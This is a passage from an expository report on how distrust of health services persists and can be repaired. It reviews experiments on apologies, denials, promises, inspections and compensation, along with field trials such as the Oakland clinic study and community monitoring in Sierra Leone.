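Distrust may also last because people keep getting new reasons for it. In Guo and Yang's version of the counting model, the patient's starting point matters less and less as she makes more visits, and her trust settles at a level that depends only on how her visits go:

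$$\text{long-run trust} = \frac{r\,w^s}{r\,w^s + (1-r)\,w^f}$$

Here $r$ is the share of visits that go well, $w^s$ is the weight she gives a good visit and $w^f$ is the weight she gives a bad one. If one visit in four goes badly and a bad visit weighs twice as much as a good one, trust settles at 0.60, even if there was never a scandal. So when people use a service regularly and still distrust it decades after a harm, the way it treats them now explains their distrust better than the harm does.

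Political campaigns can also sustain or revive distrust without any new injury. The Taliban kept using one fake vaccination drive to argue against all vaccinators. In England, opt-outs from sharing health data had been flat for years until the dispute over Palantir caused them to start rising again.

If new events renew distrust, it should jump when they occur instead of fading smoothly, and it may even grow over time. In Peru, the gap in contraceptive use between the affected municipalities and the rest kept growing until 2017. Learning should have narrowed the gap, and avoidance alone would have kept it steady. Renewal therefore fits better, unless the affected municipalities were falling behind for other reasons.

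### What each process implies for repair

More contact speeds the recovery of trust among people who still use a service and whose visits go well. Going from two visits a year to four halves the time the patient's trust takes to recover. But if half of her visits go badly, 20 visits raise her trust only from 0.40 to 0.45, which takes five years at four visits a year or ten years at two. The harm therefore has to end before any effort to bring people back begins.

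People also have to learn that the harm has ended, and a few good deeds may not convince them. In Slovic's data, Eiser and White found that a good policy, such as carefully selecting and training staff, raised trust by 3.64 points, compared with 2.50 for a single good event. A policy is probably better evidence because it covers many future cases. A local board with the authority to close the plant raised trust more than any other item.

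People who stay away from the clinic don't benefit from better care there until something brings them in. They need a low-risk first contact, such as a free home check that they can stop at any time. The choice of doctor may also help, as it did for Black men in the Oakland experiment.

Where families and neighbours pass on distrust, a messenger they already trust can reach people who would ignore the health ministry. The Danish vaccine campaign used women who had had cervical cancer as messengers. It focused on undecided parents, which was probably wise because people with settled views are hard to persuade. If a clinic continues to harm people, a woman who vouched for it may also lose her neighbours' trust.

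## Apologies, denials and promises

An organisation accused of harming people usually apologises, denies the accusation, promises to do better or refuses to comment before it changes anything. Psychologists and economists have tested these responses by randomly assigning which one each person receives. Most of the tests lasted a single class or laboratory session, so they are better evidence about people's first reaction than about how long distrust lasts.

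### An accountant who apologises or denies

Kim and colleagues filmed two versions of the job interview with an accountant accused of understating a client's gains. In one, she accepted responsibility, apologised and said it would not happen again. In the other, she denied the accusation and blamed office politics at her old firm. The 200 students rated her integrity and said how likely they were to hire her. In a second experiment, 444 students also read a ruling by the state accountancy board that found her either guilty or innocent. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

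| Accusation | Board's ruling | Integrity after apology | Integrity after denial | Hiring after apology | Hiring after denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incompetence | None | 5.32 | 4.27 | 4.56 | 4.22 |
| Dishonesty | None | 2.73 | 4.39 | 3.57 | 4.45 |
| Incompetence | Guilty | 4.60 | 2.62 | 4.21 | 2.85 |
| Dishonesty | Guilty | 2.63 | 2.72 | 4.07 | 2.82 |
| Incompetence | Innocent | 5.34 | 5.07 | 5.20 | 5.31 |
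| Dishonesty | Innocent | 3.39 | 5.30 | 4.38 | 5.67 |

Without a ruling, apologising worked better than denying after an accusation of incompetence, but denying worked better after an accusation of dishonesty. In the pilot study, the accusation of dishonesty cut the accountant's integrity rating from 5.11 to 2.14. As a rough estimate based on that drop, a denial restored about three-quarters of the loss and an apology only a fifth.

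The researchers' explanation is that an apology both admits guilt and signals an intention to do better. People judge one deception more harshly than one mistake, so admitting guilt damages trust in a careless accountant only a little, but damages trust in a dishonest one a lot. People also readily believe that the careless accountant will improve, but not that the dishonest one will. If the dishonest accountant denies the accusation instead, some doubt remains about whether she did it.

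Denial is risky if the truth comes out. When the board found the accountant guilty of an error she had denied, students rated her integrity at 2.62, compared with 4.60 if she had apologised. The denial added a lie to a mistake they would have forgiven. Students were also much less willing to hire her after a false denial of dishonesty than after a confession. But they rated her integrity about the same either way, presumably because it was already so low that another lie made little difference.

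Kim and colleagues worry that this gives guilty people a reason to lie. Their figures allow a rough estimate of how strong that reason is. If a dishonest accountant's guilt never comes out, denying it raises her hiring score by 0.88 points compared with apologising. If it does come out, the denial costs her 1.25 points. The two balance when the chance of exposure, $p$, satisfies

$$0.88\,(1-p) = 1.25\,p$$

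which gives $p = 0.41$. So she does better by lying unless she thinks the chance of exposure is above about 40 percent. The calculation combines two experiments, so the exact figure means little. For an accountant who was merely incompetent, apologising is better whether or not the truth comes out.

Innocent people can also hurt themselves by apologising. When the board cleared the accountant of dishonesty, her integrity rating was 3.39 if she had apologised and 5.30 if she had denied it. A health ministry might likewise hurt itself by apologising for a vaccine that had harmed nobody.

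The wording of the board's ruling may have made denying a mistake look more damaging than it is. The ruling reported "evidence of malfeasance" even to students who had heard that the accountant simply did not know the tax rules. Malfeasance usually means deliberate wrongdoing, so some of these students may have concluded that she was dishonest.

### Refusing to comment

Lawyers often advise clients to say nothing. In *Silence Speaks Volumes*, Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) tested this advice on 102 American business students, using a similar film but adding a version in which the accountant would neither confirm nor deny the accusation. They also tested it on 241 students in Singapore, who watched and read news reports about a chief executive. He had asked his staff to take a 10 percent pay cut and promised to give up shares worth about a tenth of his own pay, but reportedly received the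 shares anyway because his contract did not allow him to refuse them. Some students read that he had known about this restriction when he made the promise, and others read that he had not.

| Accused person | Accusation | Integrity after apology | Integrity after denial | Integrity after no comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant (US) | Incompetence | 4.98 | 4.21 | 4.17 |
| Accountant (US) | Dishonesty | 2.22 | 4.41 | 3.57 |
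| Executive (Singapore) | Incompetence | 4.70 | 3.99 | 3.60 |
| Executive (Singapore) | Dishonesty | 2.27 | 2.81 | 2.49 |

Refusing to comment was never the best response. After an accusation of incompetence, it did no better than a denial. After an accusation of dishonesty, the accountant did much better by refusing to comment than by apologizing, but this was not clearly true of the executive.

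The median student in Singapore rated the executive's refusal to comment slightly above the midpoint for legitimacy, but the refusal did little for the students' trust in him. Ferrin and colleagues draw on research suggesting that people believe a statement as soon as they understand it and reject it only if something later gives them a reason to. Unlike a denial, a refusal to comment gives them no reason to reject the accusation.

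Denying dishonesty also helped the executive much less than it helped the accountant. Compared with an apology, it raised his integrity rating by 0.54 points and hers by 2.19. This may be because company records would show whether he had received the shares, while an accountant's intent is hard to prove. If so, denial should help least where an organisation has records of what it did.

### Companies accused of bribery

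People might judge a company differently from a person. *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt* (Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis, 2017) reports an experiment with 282 students at Lund University in Sweden. The students read newspaper articles about an invented energy company, Renergi, whose executives were suspected of bribing foreign officials. Half of them were given thin evidence, while the others read that a hidden camera had filmed an Indian official taking a bribe from a Renergi executive. In a second article, the company either admitted the bribery and apologised or dismissed the allegations as groundless.

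When the evidence was weak, Renergi did better on every measure after a denial than after an apology. Among students who had read about the film, its integrity rating was still higher after a denial (3.16) than after an apology (2.43). But those students were about equally willing to rely on the company after either response, so "outperforms" is a little too strong.

Students rated the strength of the hidden-camera evidence at 4.84 out of 7 on average, so many of them could still think Renergi was telling the truth. The accountant's denial was most damaging after an official body had ruled against her, and Renergi faced no such ruling. Fuoli and colleagues also suggest that Swedes, who trust their courts and live in one of the world's least corrupt countries, may have found the accusation hard to believe.

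In another experiment, with 368 participants, people found an organisation's apology for an ethical failure more credible than an excuse or a refusal to accept blame, which raised their trust. But they also held the organisation more responsible, which lowered it. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how believable a denial would be. Denying rather than apologising raised students' willingness to rely on Renergi by 0.72 points when the evidence against it was thin, but by only 0.15 points with the film.

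Older research on corporate crises usually favoured apologies. Fuoli and colleagues note that most of it dealt with accidents, such as plane crashes and faulty products, which people probably blamed on incompetence. Some of the apologies also came with extras, such as an offer to pay medical bills.

Whether an apology is spoken or written may also matter. *Verbal or Written?* (2022) reports three experiments in which spoken apologies worked better after competence violations and written ones after integrity violations. The accountant apologised aloud, so a written apology might have worked better when she was accused of dishonesty. But Renergi and the Singapore executive apologised in print, and both apologies still did worse than denials after integrity violations.

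### Promises and lies in a repeated game

None of these participants had lost anything themselves. Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, studied 262 people who played a game for money. In each of seven rounds, a participant received six dollars and could keep it or pass it to a partner. Passing tripled the money to 18 dollars, and the partner then decided how much to return. The partner in fact followed a script, returning nothing in the first two rounds and nine dollars in each round after that. Participants learned his choice even when they had kept their money.

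Before rounds 1 and 2, the partner sent half of the participants false messages saying he would return 12 dollars. Before round 3, he sent each participant a promise to return nine dollars every time, an apology, both, or no message.

The lies worked at first. Judging by the average earnings that Schweitzer and colleagues report, people who received the lies passed the money 66 percent of the time in rounds 1 and 2, compared with 45 percent for the others. The table gives estimates for the next four rounds, comparing each promise or apology with no message after the same start.

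| Estimated effect on the share who passed, in percentage points | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies in rounds 1 and 2, no later message | 0 | −15 | −30 | −36 |
| Promise, no earlier lies | +58 | +35 | +15 | +7 |
| Promise after lies | +7 | +12 | +11 | +10 |
| Apology, no earlier lies | +6 | +7 | +4 | +2 |

In round 3, people who had received no further message were equally unlikely to pass the money whether or not the partner had lied. The partner then began to return nine dollars. People he had only short-changed soon started to pass the money again, but people he had also lied to held back, and by round 6 the gap between the two groups was 36 points. The lies slowed the recovery of trust without deepening the initial loss, and a slower recovery would lengthen the half-life of distrust.

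A promise from a partner who had not lied restored much of the trust at once. Its advantage then shrank, because people who had received no promise saw him behave well and regained trust too. The promise therefore sped up the recovery of trust but hardly raised the level it reached. When the partner had lied, a promise did little in round 3. The apology had no detectable effect in any of these rounds. Unlike the accountant's apology, it included no promise, so some of the benefit that Kim and colleagues attribute to apologising may come from the accountant's promise.

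Participants' ratings of their partner did not quite match their behavior. At the end of the game, those who had received a promise and no earlier lies rated their partner's trustworthiness at 4.77 on a 7-point scale, compared with 3.48 among those who had received neither a promise nor lies. Yet by round 6 the two groups were passing the money almost equally often.

Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust never fully recovers after deception. Their experiment can't quite show this, because participants made only four more decisions before hearing that the next round was the last. The conclusion relies on extending a fitted curve beyond those rounds. On that curve, about 89 percent of people eventually pass the money if their partner has not lied, compared with about 52 percent if he has. People who received the false messages also passed the money more often in the first two rounds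 and so missed out on more of it, which may explain some of their later caution.

In another respect, the game makes recovery look too easy, because participants saw how the partner behaved even when they did not trust him. A patient who stays away from a clinic does not see how it now treats people.

### Apologies to Uber riders

The largest test took place outside the laboratory. *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019) studied 1.5 million Uber customers in six large US markets whose trips had taken much longer than the app predicted, usually by at least 10 to 15 minutes. After a very late trip, customers spent 5 to 10 percent less with Uber than similar customers who arrived on time.

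The economists randomly divided the customers into eight groups. One group received no message and another received a five-dollar coupon for a future trip. The other six received one of three apologies by email, with or without the coupon. In the basic apology, Uber expressed regret that the trip had fallen short. In another, it also admitted that the wrong estimate was its fault, and in the third it said it was working hard on more reliable arrival times. The table shows estimated spending compared with the group that received no message, after subtracting the value of any coupons.

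| Message | Over 7 days | Over 84 days |
|---|---|---|
| Basic apology | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Admission of fault | +0.6% | −0.6% |
| Promise to improve | −0.2% | −1.4% |
| Coupon only | +1.5% | +0.8% |
| Basic apology and coupon | +1.5% | +0.9% |
| Admission of fault and coupon | +1.3% | +1.1% |
| Promise to improve and coupon | +0.8% | −0.6% |

An apology without a coupon had no clear effect on spending in the first week. Across the three wordings combined, customers who received one spent slightly less over 12 weeks than those who heard nothing. The coupon alone raised first-week spending by about 1.5 percent, recovering perhaps 15 to 30 percent of what a very late trip cost Uber. The wording that promised to improve did worst, although the differences between the wordings could be due to chance.

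Some customers later had a second or third late trip, and each time the economists randomly gave half of a subsample another apology. The second apology made no significant difference. A third apology that came with a coupon lowered spending compared with that of customers who had three late trips but only two apologies. Halperin and colleagues think customers take an apology as a promise to do better and resent the company more when it breaks that promise. This is plausible, but a third apology without a coupon should then also have lowered spending, and it had no significant effect.

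A late trip is a competence violation, the kind for which apologies worked well in the accountant experiments, so Uber's results are disappointing. Part of the reason may be that customers opened only about 30 percent of the emails, and that an email a marketing department writes for thousands of people is not much like a person apologising on film. But a similar experiment by the ride company Via, cited by Halperin and colleagues, also found no significant benefit from an apology without a coupon. *Toward An Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (2022), the published version of the Uber study, again concludes that "money speaks louder than words".

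### Applying the experiments to real harms

Apologies worked best on onlookers. In the repeated game and at Uber, where participants had themselves lost money or time, an apology alone had almost no effect. This may be a coincidence, since those two experiments differ from the others in many ways, but it gives reason to doubt that the students' ratings predict how victims would react.

Most of the participants were also judging strangers. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which, after a short relationship, admitting an offence restored cooperation better than denying it, while after a longer one denial could work better. People usually have a much longer history with their health service than with a job applicant. The longest follow-up in these experiments was 12 weeks, in Uber's, whereas distrust in Central Africa has lasted for decades.

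But the experiments may exaggerate the cost of apologising for old harms. The accountant admitted her own dishonesty, whereas Mette Frederiksen apologised for a programme that began before she was born, so her admission revealed little about her own character. Records and testimony had also established much of what happened in Greenland, so a denial would have convinced few people. The closest match in the table is the accountant whom the board found guilty of dishonesty. When she apologised instead of denying it, students rated her integrity no lower and were more willing to hire her.

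That is an argument by analogy, and there is too little field evidence to check it. For example, the 1998 survey of trust in doctors came a year after the presidential apology for Tuskegee, but there are no earlier figures to compare its results with.

The HPV vaccine scares show that even a true denial may not be enough to restore trust. In Japan, a government committee rejected the link between the vaccine and the reported illnesses within a year of the first news stories, but vaccination stayed very low until the government resumed its recommendation in 2022.

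### False denials and cheap apologies

The researchers measured how much trust came back, not how much should have. If Renergi had bribed officials, the students who believed its denial were wrong to do so. A false denial can restore more trust than an honest apology, but it deceives people again, and the repeated game suggests that trust will recover more slowly once they find out.

It would be better to judge a response by whether it helps people distinguish those who deserve trust from those who do not. Suppose that 60 percent of accused companies are innocent and that all of these deny the accusation. If a share $d$ of the guilty ones deny it too, the chance that a company is innocent, given that it denies, is

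$$\frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.4\,d}$$

If 60 percent of accused companies are innocent and all of those deny the accusation, the value of a denial as evidence depends on how many guilty companies confess. If half of them confess, 75 percent of the companies that issue denials are innocent, so a denial is some evidence of innocence. If they all deny it, the figure is 60 percent, which is what people would have assumed without hearing from the company. The students in these experiments may have believed denials partly because they expected some guilty people to confess. If every guilty company issued a denial, as the results appear to favor, denials would probably stop working.

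The same reasoning applies to apologies. In Halperin and colleagues' model, a customer does not know whether a company is good or bad, and she stays if she thinks it more likely to be good than the alternative. The company apologises if

$$\pi\,[F(b_1) - F(b_0)] > \kappa$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit from keeping the customer, $b_1$ and $b_0$ are her beliefs that the company is good if it apologises and if it does not, $F$ turns each belief into the chance that she stays, and $\kappa$ is the cost of apologising. Customers learn something from an apology only if it costs enough to put off bad companies, which would otherwise apologise as readily as good ones. A good company can afford to pay more because it expects to keep its customers for longer, while a bad one will lose them when they find out what it is like.

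A promise is just as easy to make, but people can later check whether the company kept it. In the repeated game, checking took a few minutes. When a hospital promises never again to treat anyone without consent, a patient may have no way to check for years unless someone else inspects the hospital.

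## Compensation, outside control and changed practice

Structural repair, such as regular inspection of a hospital, restores trust by changing what a party can do or gain. Patients then only have to believe that the hospital would get caught, or would lose too much, if it cheated again, whereas an apology requires them to believe that it has become more honest. That should make structural repair most useful after a deception, since few people will believe a proven liar who says he has changed.

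### Why control might restore trust or damage it

Suppose a hospital can save an amount $g$ by treating patients without proper consent. If inspectors would catch it with probability $q$, and it would then lose $H$, cheating does not pay as long as

$$qH > g$$

If an offence saves the offender 1 million dollars and inspectors would catch one offence in ten, the penalty has to exceed 10 million to deter it. If an outside board sees every case, a little over 1 million is enough. Better inspection can therefore make up for lighter penalties, and vice versa. A law can also remove the means of doing harm, for example by letting only independent clinics carry out sterilisations.

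Outside inspection still requires patients to trust the inspector. This is a serious obstacle when the government itself did the harm. A federal inspector might not have reassured Black men in Alabama in 1973, because a federal agency had run the Tuskegee study.

Outside control can arguably also damage trust, or at least stop it from growing. Suppose half of all companies are honest, and the other half each have a 50 percent chance of cheating in any year when nobody is watching. A customer who sees one clean year becomes 67 percent sure that a company is honest, and after three clean years she is 89 percent sure. If inspections keep every company from cheating, a clean year is no evidence of honesty, so she is still only 50 percent sure when the inspectors leave. But she was safe while they were there. Without them, she would have faced a 25 percent chance of being cheated in any year and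 might have stayed away altogether.

It also matters whether the company chose the inspections. Economists use the word "hostage" for something valuable that a party puts at risk and loses if it misbehaves. Raub's *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (2009) surveys models in which a voluntary hostage both binds the party that posts it and signals that this party is trustworthy. A hostage can bind a company even if someone else imposes it, but it signals trustworthiness only if the company chose it. Suppose 80 percent of honest companies and 20 percent of dishonest ones would volunteer for inspections. A customer who initially gave a company a 50 percent chance of being honest should raise that to 80 percent if it volunteers, and lower it to 20 percent if it holds out until the government forces it. If the government orders inspections before anyone has had the chance to volunteer, the company's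 participation gives her no evidence about its honesty.

### Voluntary and imposed inspections

Nakayachi and Watabe (2005), in *Restoring trustworthiness after adverse events*, tested whether this difference matters. They were partly responding to events in Japan, where the government tightened its checks on beef after finding a cow with BSE (mad cow disease). A company that tried to ship infected meat would have been caught and ruined, yet consumers kept avoiding beef for a long time.

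In one experiment, 198 Japanese students read a real newspaper article about a musical instrument maker's recall of 1,073 electric pianos because of a risk of electric shock. They then read that the company had let a committee of academics and consumer representatives inspect its factory on demand, and had promised to close the factory if the committee found any deception. The committee, they read, found nothing wrong and disbanded. Half of the students were told that the company had offered these measures itself, and half that it had agreed to them after pressure from the government and consumer groups. On a scale from 1 to 5, students rated the company's motives at 3.81 if it had volunteered and 2.77 if it had not.

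That comparison can't show whether volunteering raised trust or giving in to demands lowered it, so the second experiment, with 313 students, added a group that read nothing about inspections. This time the company was a fast-food chain that had used chicken from Thailand during an outbreak of bird flu. All the students read that it had since changed its supplier.

| Measure (scale from 1 to 5) | Voluntary inspections | Imposed inspections | No inspections |
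|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the company's motives | 3.35 | 2.65 | 2.48 |
| Change in that trust since before the incident | −0.02 | −0.70 | −0.86 |
| Trust in its ability | 3.18 | 2.99 | 2.89 |
| Intention to eat there | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.33 |

Voluntary inspections restored nearly all of the lost trust in the chain's motives. Imposed inspections restored perhaps a fifth, and that difference from no inspections could be due to chance. But students were equally willing to eat at the restaurant after either kind of inspection, and more willing than without any. So imposed inspections seem to have made students more willing to eat there, as structural repair is supposed to do, even though they did not persuade students that the company was good.

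They also did not make the company look worse than having no inspections did, although the argument about signals implies that they would if a company had waited for orders. This is only one experiment, and the offence was mild, since the chain had not deceived anyone and the bird flu was not its fault.

Good news alone may explain the result for eating at the restaurant. Students in both inspection groups also read that the committee had checked the company repeatedly and found no problems, while the third group read no such report. Students in all three groups thought future incidents about equally likely, so it is doubtful that they saw the inspections as protection. In another pair of questionnaire experiments, with 561 Japanese students, satisfactory management without any inspections or penalties improved a company's reputation for integrity about as much as voluntary controls did,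 while imposed controls did not improve it.

In the first experiment, it also mattered more whether inspections were voluntary or imposed among students with a good opinion of the instrument maker than among those with a poor one. A hospital that invites inspectors in may therefore find it easier to win back disappointed supporters than to win over people who already thought poorly of it.

### What happens when the control ends

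In Nakayachi and Watabe's third experiment, 44 students each received 500 yen in real money, about five dollars, and could give any part of it to a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. The partner would take the money to another room, where it would triple, and could then come back to share everything equally or leave with all of it. If a student gave all 500 yen, the partner would end up with 2,000 yen by leaving or 1,000 by coming back.

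Before the student decided, the partner left his wallet and phone in the room. These were worth more than 2,000 yen, so it would have been foolish for him to leave with the money. In one group he offered to leave them, and in the other the experimenter told him to. Students rated the partner who offered as more trustworthy, by 5.32 to 4.20 on a nine-point scale, but gave both partners about the same amount. The control therefore worked even when students trusted the partner less.

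Then the experimenter pretended that leaving the valuables had been a mistake and restarted the game without them. Students now gave more to the partner who had volunteered the valuables than to the one who had left them on orders. This doesn't show that imposed control reduced trust, because no group played without valuables from the start. Students may have given the second partner what they would have given any stranger.

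If this result carries over to real institutions, a government that imposes inspections after a scandal should plan to keep them even after people return, or give the institution some freedom to earn its own reputation. A hospital, for example, could earn one by publishing its mistakes before the law requires it to.

### Penance and regulation

Companies can also punish themselves or accept new rules. In *Understanding the Effects of Substantive Responses on Trust Following a Transgression*, Dirks, Kim and colleagues (2011) call these responses penance and regulation, and compare them in four experiments. According to *Regaining trust after a transgression* (2011), a summary from the University of Southern California, two of the experiments used a game in which a virtual partner suddenly kept all the money the players had earned together. The other two used a story similar to that of the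 Singapore executive who broke his promise to share in a pay cut.

Dirks and colleagues found that penance and regulation could both repair trust, but only to the extent that people took them as a sign of repentance. Apologies worked in the same way. Signs of repentance also did more to repair trust after a competence violation than after an integrity violation. Regulation restored trust by making people believe in the offender's good character, which fits poorly with the theory of structural repair, in which rules are useful precisely because nobody has to hold that belief.

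Separating trust from use makes the two findings easier to reconcile. Rules that nobody sees as a sign of repentance may do little to improve people's opinion of a company but still get them to deal with it, as the wallet did in the Japanese game. A person deciding whether to have a blood test needs to know only that the nurse won't harm her this time, but if she is deciding whether to enrol a child in a ten-year study, she needs to believe that the researchers will behave well in situations the rules don't cover.

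Peter Kim, one of the researchers, gives the example of Anthony Weiner, an American congressman who resigned in 2011 after a sexting scandal. Kim argues that the resignation would not restore any trust because Weiner clearly had no choice, but that it could have if people had thought he was punishing himself. By this reasoning, a company in trouble should ask for government oversight before anyone demands it. The summary also reports that preventive measures and promises of money sometimes did less to restore trust than a convincing apology, and that regulation worked when an apology came with it.

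### How much to pay

Victims often ask for money, and not only because they need it. Szanton et al. (2025) showed 300 people 16 descriptions of prejudiced behaviour by a high-status person who then apologised, made reparation, did both or did neither. Reparation improved people's view of the response more than an apology did, and in some cases adding an apology to reparation made no difference. This agrees with the Uber experiment, in which a coupon helped but an apology did not. But token payments seem to achieve little. Imada et al. (2023) found that adding a trivial sum to an apology made it no more or less effective.

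*In Money We Trust?* (Desmet, de Cremer and van Dijk, 2011) reports four experiments on compensation that exceeds the damage. In one, each of 213 students believed that a partner was dividing 20 chips that improved the chance of winning 20 euros. The partner first gave the student five chips, then another four, five or six, leaving the student with slightly less than half, exactly half or slightly more than half.

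Some students knew only that they had received five chips. Their trust in the partner rose by 1.45 points on a seven-point scale if he made the shares equal and by 2.44 if he gave them the extra chip. Others had reason to think that the unfair split was deliberate, because the partner had either lied about how many chips he had or said openly that he was keeping 15 of the 20. For them, the extra chip made no difference. Their trust rose by 1.60 or 1.87 points after an equal split and by 1.55 or 1.65 with the extra chip.

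The pattern was the same when the sums were larger and the students had to act on their trust. In another experiment, 98 students played a game in which they could give up to ten chips to a partner who had short-changed and then compensated them. If he might have made the unfair split by mistake, they gave him 4.83 chips on average after fair compensation and 7.61 after double that amount. If he had clearly meant it, they gave him about four chips whichever amount he had paid.

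In *More Money, More Trust?*, Haesevoets, Reinders Folmer and van Hiel (2014) found that victims trusted the offender less after overcompensation than after equal compensation, while onlookers trusted the offender about the same in both cases. Perhaps some people see the extra money as an attempt to buy them off. The case for paying more than the cost of the damage is weak, and neither group of researchers supports it for deliberate harms.

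It is less clear whether fair compensation restores trust. In the experiment with 213 students, trust rose after every kind of compensation, even a stingy payment after a lie. But every student received something, so there was no comparison group to measure how much trust would have recovered without compensation. A chip is also easy to replace, whereas nobody can work out what would make up for sterilising a woman without her consent, and she may regard any sum as too small.

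### When a court orders the payment

Most offenders pay compensation because someone forces them to. Desmet, de Cremer and van Dijk (2010), in *On the Psychology of Financial Compensations to Restore Fairness Transgressions*, compared voluntary and forced compensation in a game with 146 students, 130 of whom gave ten coins to a partner. The coins tripled to 30, and the partner returned none, but he later paid back 10, 15 or 20. Half of the students read that he had chosen to pay, and the others that a third person had forced him to. In the next round, students received ten new coins and chose how many to give him.

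| Compensation | Coins given after voluntary payment | Coins given after forced payment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 coins (the original stake) | 2.65 | 5.39 |
| 15 coins (half of the total) | 5.33 | 5.00 |
| 20 coins (more than half) | 7.71 | 5.00 |

Students treated the amount as evidence of what their partner was like when he chose it, but it had no effect when someone else did. Desmet and colleagues conclude that forcing people to pay has a drawback, because victims no longer learn anything from a generous payment. Their figures also support a more favourable view of courts, because compulsion removed the penalty for a mean payment as well as the reward for a generous one, and did not reduce trust overall. Averaged over the three amounts, students gave 5.2 coins after voluntary payments and 5.1 after forced ones.

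Whether voluntary or court-ordered compensation is better then depends on what offenders would pay if left alone. If most would offer only the bare minimum, a court order leads to more trust as well as more money. However, the students may have expected the third person to step in again, although they had been told that the intervention was a single event and might not recur. If so, they were relying on the third person more than on their partner.

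Denmark's payments to Greenlandic women fall between voluntary and court-ordered compensation, because parliament passed the compensation law after some of the women had gone to court. People who believe the lawsuits forced Denmark to pay will probably see little evidence of goodwill in the size of the payments. The women are owed the money whether or not it increases trust in Danish doctors.

Another limitation of the laboratory results is that participants usually made up their minds alone, whereas victims talk to each other. *Repairing Trust with Individuals vs. Groups* (Kim, Cooper and colleagues, 2012) found that groups were generally harder to win back than individuals, although this difference disappeared when the offender's response suited the type of violation. A village where everyone has a relative with the same story is likely to be harder to win back than a student deciding alone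 in a laboratory.

### Changing who provides the care

The Oakland experiment is one of the best tests of changed practice outside the laboratory. For *Does Diversity Matter for Health?*, Alsan, Garrick and Graziani (2018) recruited more than 1,300 Black men at 19 barbershops and two flea markets in and around Oakland in the autumn and winter of 2017–18. They gave each man a coupon for a free health check at a clinic they opened on eleven Saturdays, and offered 50 dollars for coming and a free ride. About half of the men came. They were poorer, less healthy and less likely to have a regular doctor than the men who didn't come.

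At the clinic, a tablet randomly assigned each man to one of 14 male doctors, six of them Black, and showed him the doctor's photograph. The man chose which tests he wanted, then met the doctor and could change his mind. The doctors knew that the aim was to get more Black men to accept preventive care, but the researchers did not tell them that their race was part of the experiment.

Men chose about the same tests whether or not the doctor in the photograph was Black. Their choices differed by the doctor's race only after they had met him.

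| Test | Accepted with a non-Black doctor (approximate) | Increase with a Black doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 73% | 11 points |
| Body mass index | 60% | 16 points |
| Diabetes (finger prick) | 41% | 20 points |
| Cholesterol (finger prick) | 37% | 26 points |

Both Black doctors and doctors who were not Black persuaded some men to accept the first two tests. Only the Black doctors persuaded more men to give blood, which presumably takes more trust. Men also talked more to the Black doctors about their health, especially the men who went on to have a blood test. Alsan and colleagues think better communication explains the result. They found little sign that the Black doctors were simply better at their job, since patients rated both groups equally highly. And among 12 clients who were not Black, those who saw a Black doctor were less likely to choose the blood tests, though that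 sample is too small to show much.

The study had only six Black doctors, so the result could still depend on who happened to apply. The effect remained when the economists left out the most persuasive Black doctor and the least persuasive non-Black one. But when they calculated how often chance alone would produce such differences between 14 doctors, the results for blood pressure and body mass index were not significant by the usual standard.

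Offering money also made men more likely to choose a flu vaccination, at least at first. About 20 percent chose it on the tablet without payment. An offer of five dollars raised this by 19 percentage points, and an offer of ten dollars raised it by 30. But once they met the doctor, 18 percent of these men turned down the injection if the doctor was Black, and 26 percent did if the doctor was not. Black doctors persuaded about a quarter of the men who had refused both the money and the vaccination to have it.

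The experiment lasted one visit, so it does not show whether the men went back to a doctor later. Alsan and colleagues estimate that Black doctors could close 19 percent of the gap between Black and white men in deaths from heart disease and strokes. This assumes that men who learn of a problem get treatment and stick to it, and that there are enough Black doctors. Black men are about 12 percent of American men but 3 percent of male doctors, and fewer Black men started medical school in 2014 than in 1978.

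The Oakland trial shows that a different kind of encounter can get wary people to accept care they would otherwise refuse. The men first had to come to the clinic, and the trial offered them 50 dollars and a free ride to get them there. It is not quite a test of repair, because the clinic had not harmed anyone and the men had not been asked to forgive the Public Health Service.

### Giving residents a say over clinics and police

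Monitoring by patients can also lead clinics to change. About two years before the 2014 Ebola outbreak, Christensen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned some government clinics in Sierra Leone to community monitoring, in which residents and staff met to review the clinic's performance and agree on improvements. Residents used these clinics more and were more satisfied with them. During the outbreak, the areas around these clinics reported more Ebola cases but had fewer deaths from the disease, probably because people with symptoms were more willing to come forward.

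This is the most encouraging field result because it appeared long after the programme began, in a crisis where distrust could lead to deaths. But outside control may not have been essential. In other clinics, the researchers offered staff awards for good work instead, and those clinics also attracted more patients. Care seemed to get better under both programmes.

Efforts to build trust in the police were less successful. Blair and colleagues (2021) ran coordinated trials of community policing in six countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Officers patrolled on foot more often and held meetings with residents. Neither trust in the police nor crime improved measurably. This may be partly because commanders moved to other posts and officers lacked the means to deal with the problems residents raised. A resident who reports a broken street light at a meeting and finds it still broken a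 year later has little reason to trust the police more.

The two trials differ in too many ways to compare directly. Still, their results fit the counting model of trust, in which extra contact helps only if most of it goes well. They also suggest that a forum for complaints helps little unless someone can act on the complaints. In the nuclear power survey, the board that raised trust so much had legal authority to close the plant.

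### Reforms and an apology after Tuskegee

After the Tuskegee syphilis study, the United States made major reforms to the oversight of medical research. Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974, and federal rules came to require that an independent board review experiments on people and that participants give informed consent. President Clinton apologized for the study in 1997. It would be useful to know whether the reforms or the apology restored any trust.

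The shortfall in doctor visits among older Black men near Tuskegee persisted for at least three years after Congress acted. This is some evidence that the law failed to restore trust, but not proof. The law applied to the whole country at once, so there is no region without it for comparison, and visits might have fallen further if Congress had done nothing. Its rules also covered research, while these men were avoiding ordinary care, so a board that reviews experiments at universities would do little for a man who worried that his own doctor would mistreat him.

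The effect of the apology is even harder to assess, because there are no earlier figures to compare with the 1998 survey of trust in doctors. Black men living closer to Tuskegee were still more mistrustful that year, so the apology had not removed the pattern, though it may have weakened it.

One man at the Oakland clinic refused the flu vaccination out of "fear of being experimented on". Alsan and colleagues point out that he was in fact in an experiment. Researchers had obtained his written consent and, unlike the men in Macon County, he was free to say no. The reforms had made him much safer than those men but had not won his trust.

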